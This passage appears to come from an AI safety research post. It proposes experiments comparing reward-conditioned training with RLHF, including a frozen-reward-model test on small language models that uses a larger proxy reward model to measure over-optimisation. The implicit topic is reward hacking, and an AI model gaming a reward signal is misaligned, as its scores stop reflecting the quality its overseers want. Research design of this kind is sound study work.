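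| Give the Online Decision Transformer much more practice and try other benchmarks | Robots and language models have improved over several rounds, with other methods |
| Train in rounds on an Atari game until the model beats people | Lee, Nachum and colleagues slightly exceeded human scores, using only recorded play |

The frozen-reward-model experiment is the most direct test for language models. Kolb has proposed a version with small language models, using regularised reinforcement learning as the baseline and possibly a larger reward model as a proxy for true quality. The fairest comparison would be between outputs with equal scores from the training reward model. If reward conditioning and RLHF gave equally good text at each score, the safety advantage would come only from stopping at a lower score, which an RLHF developer can also do.
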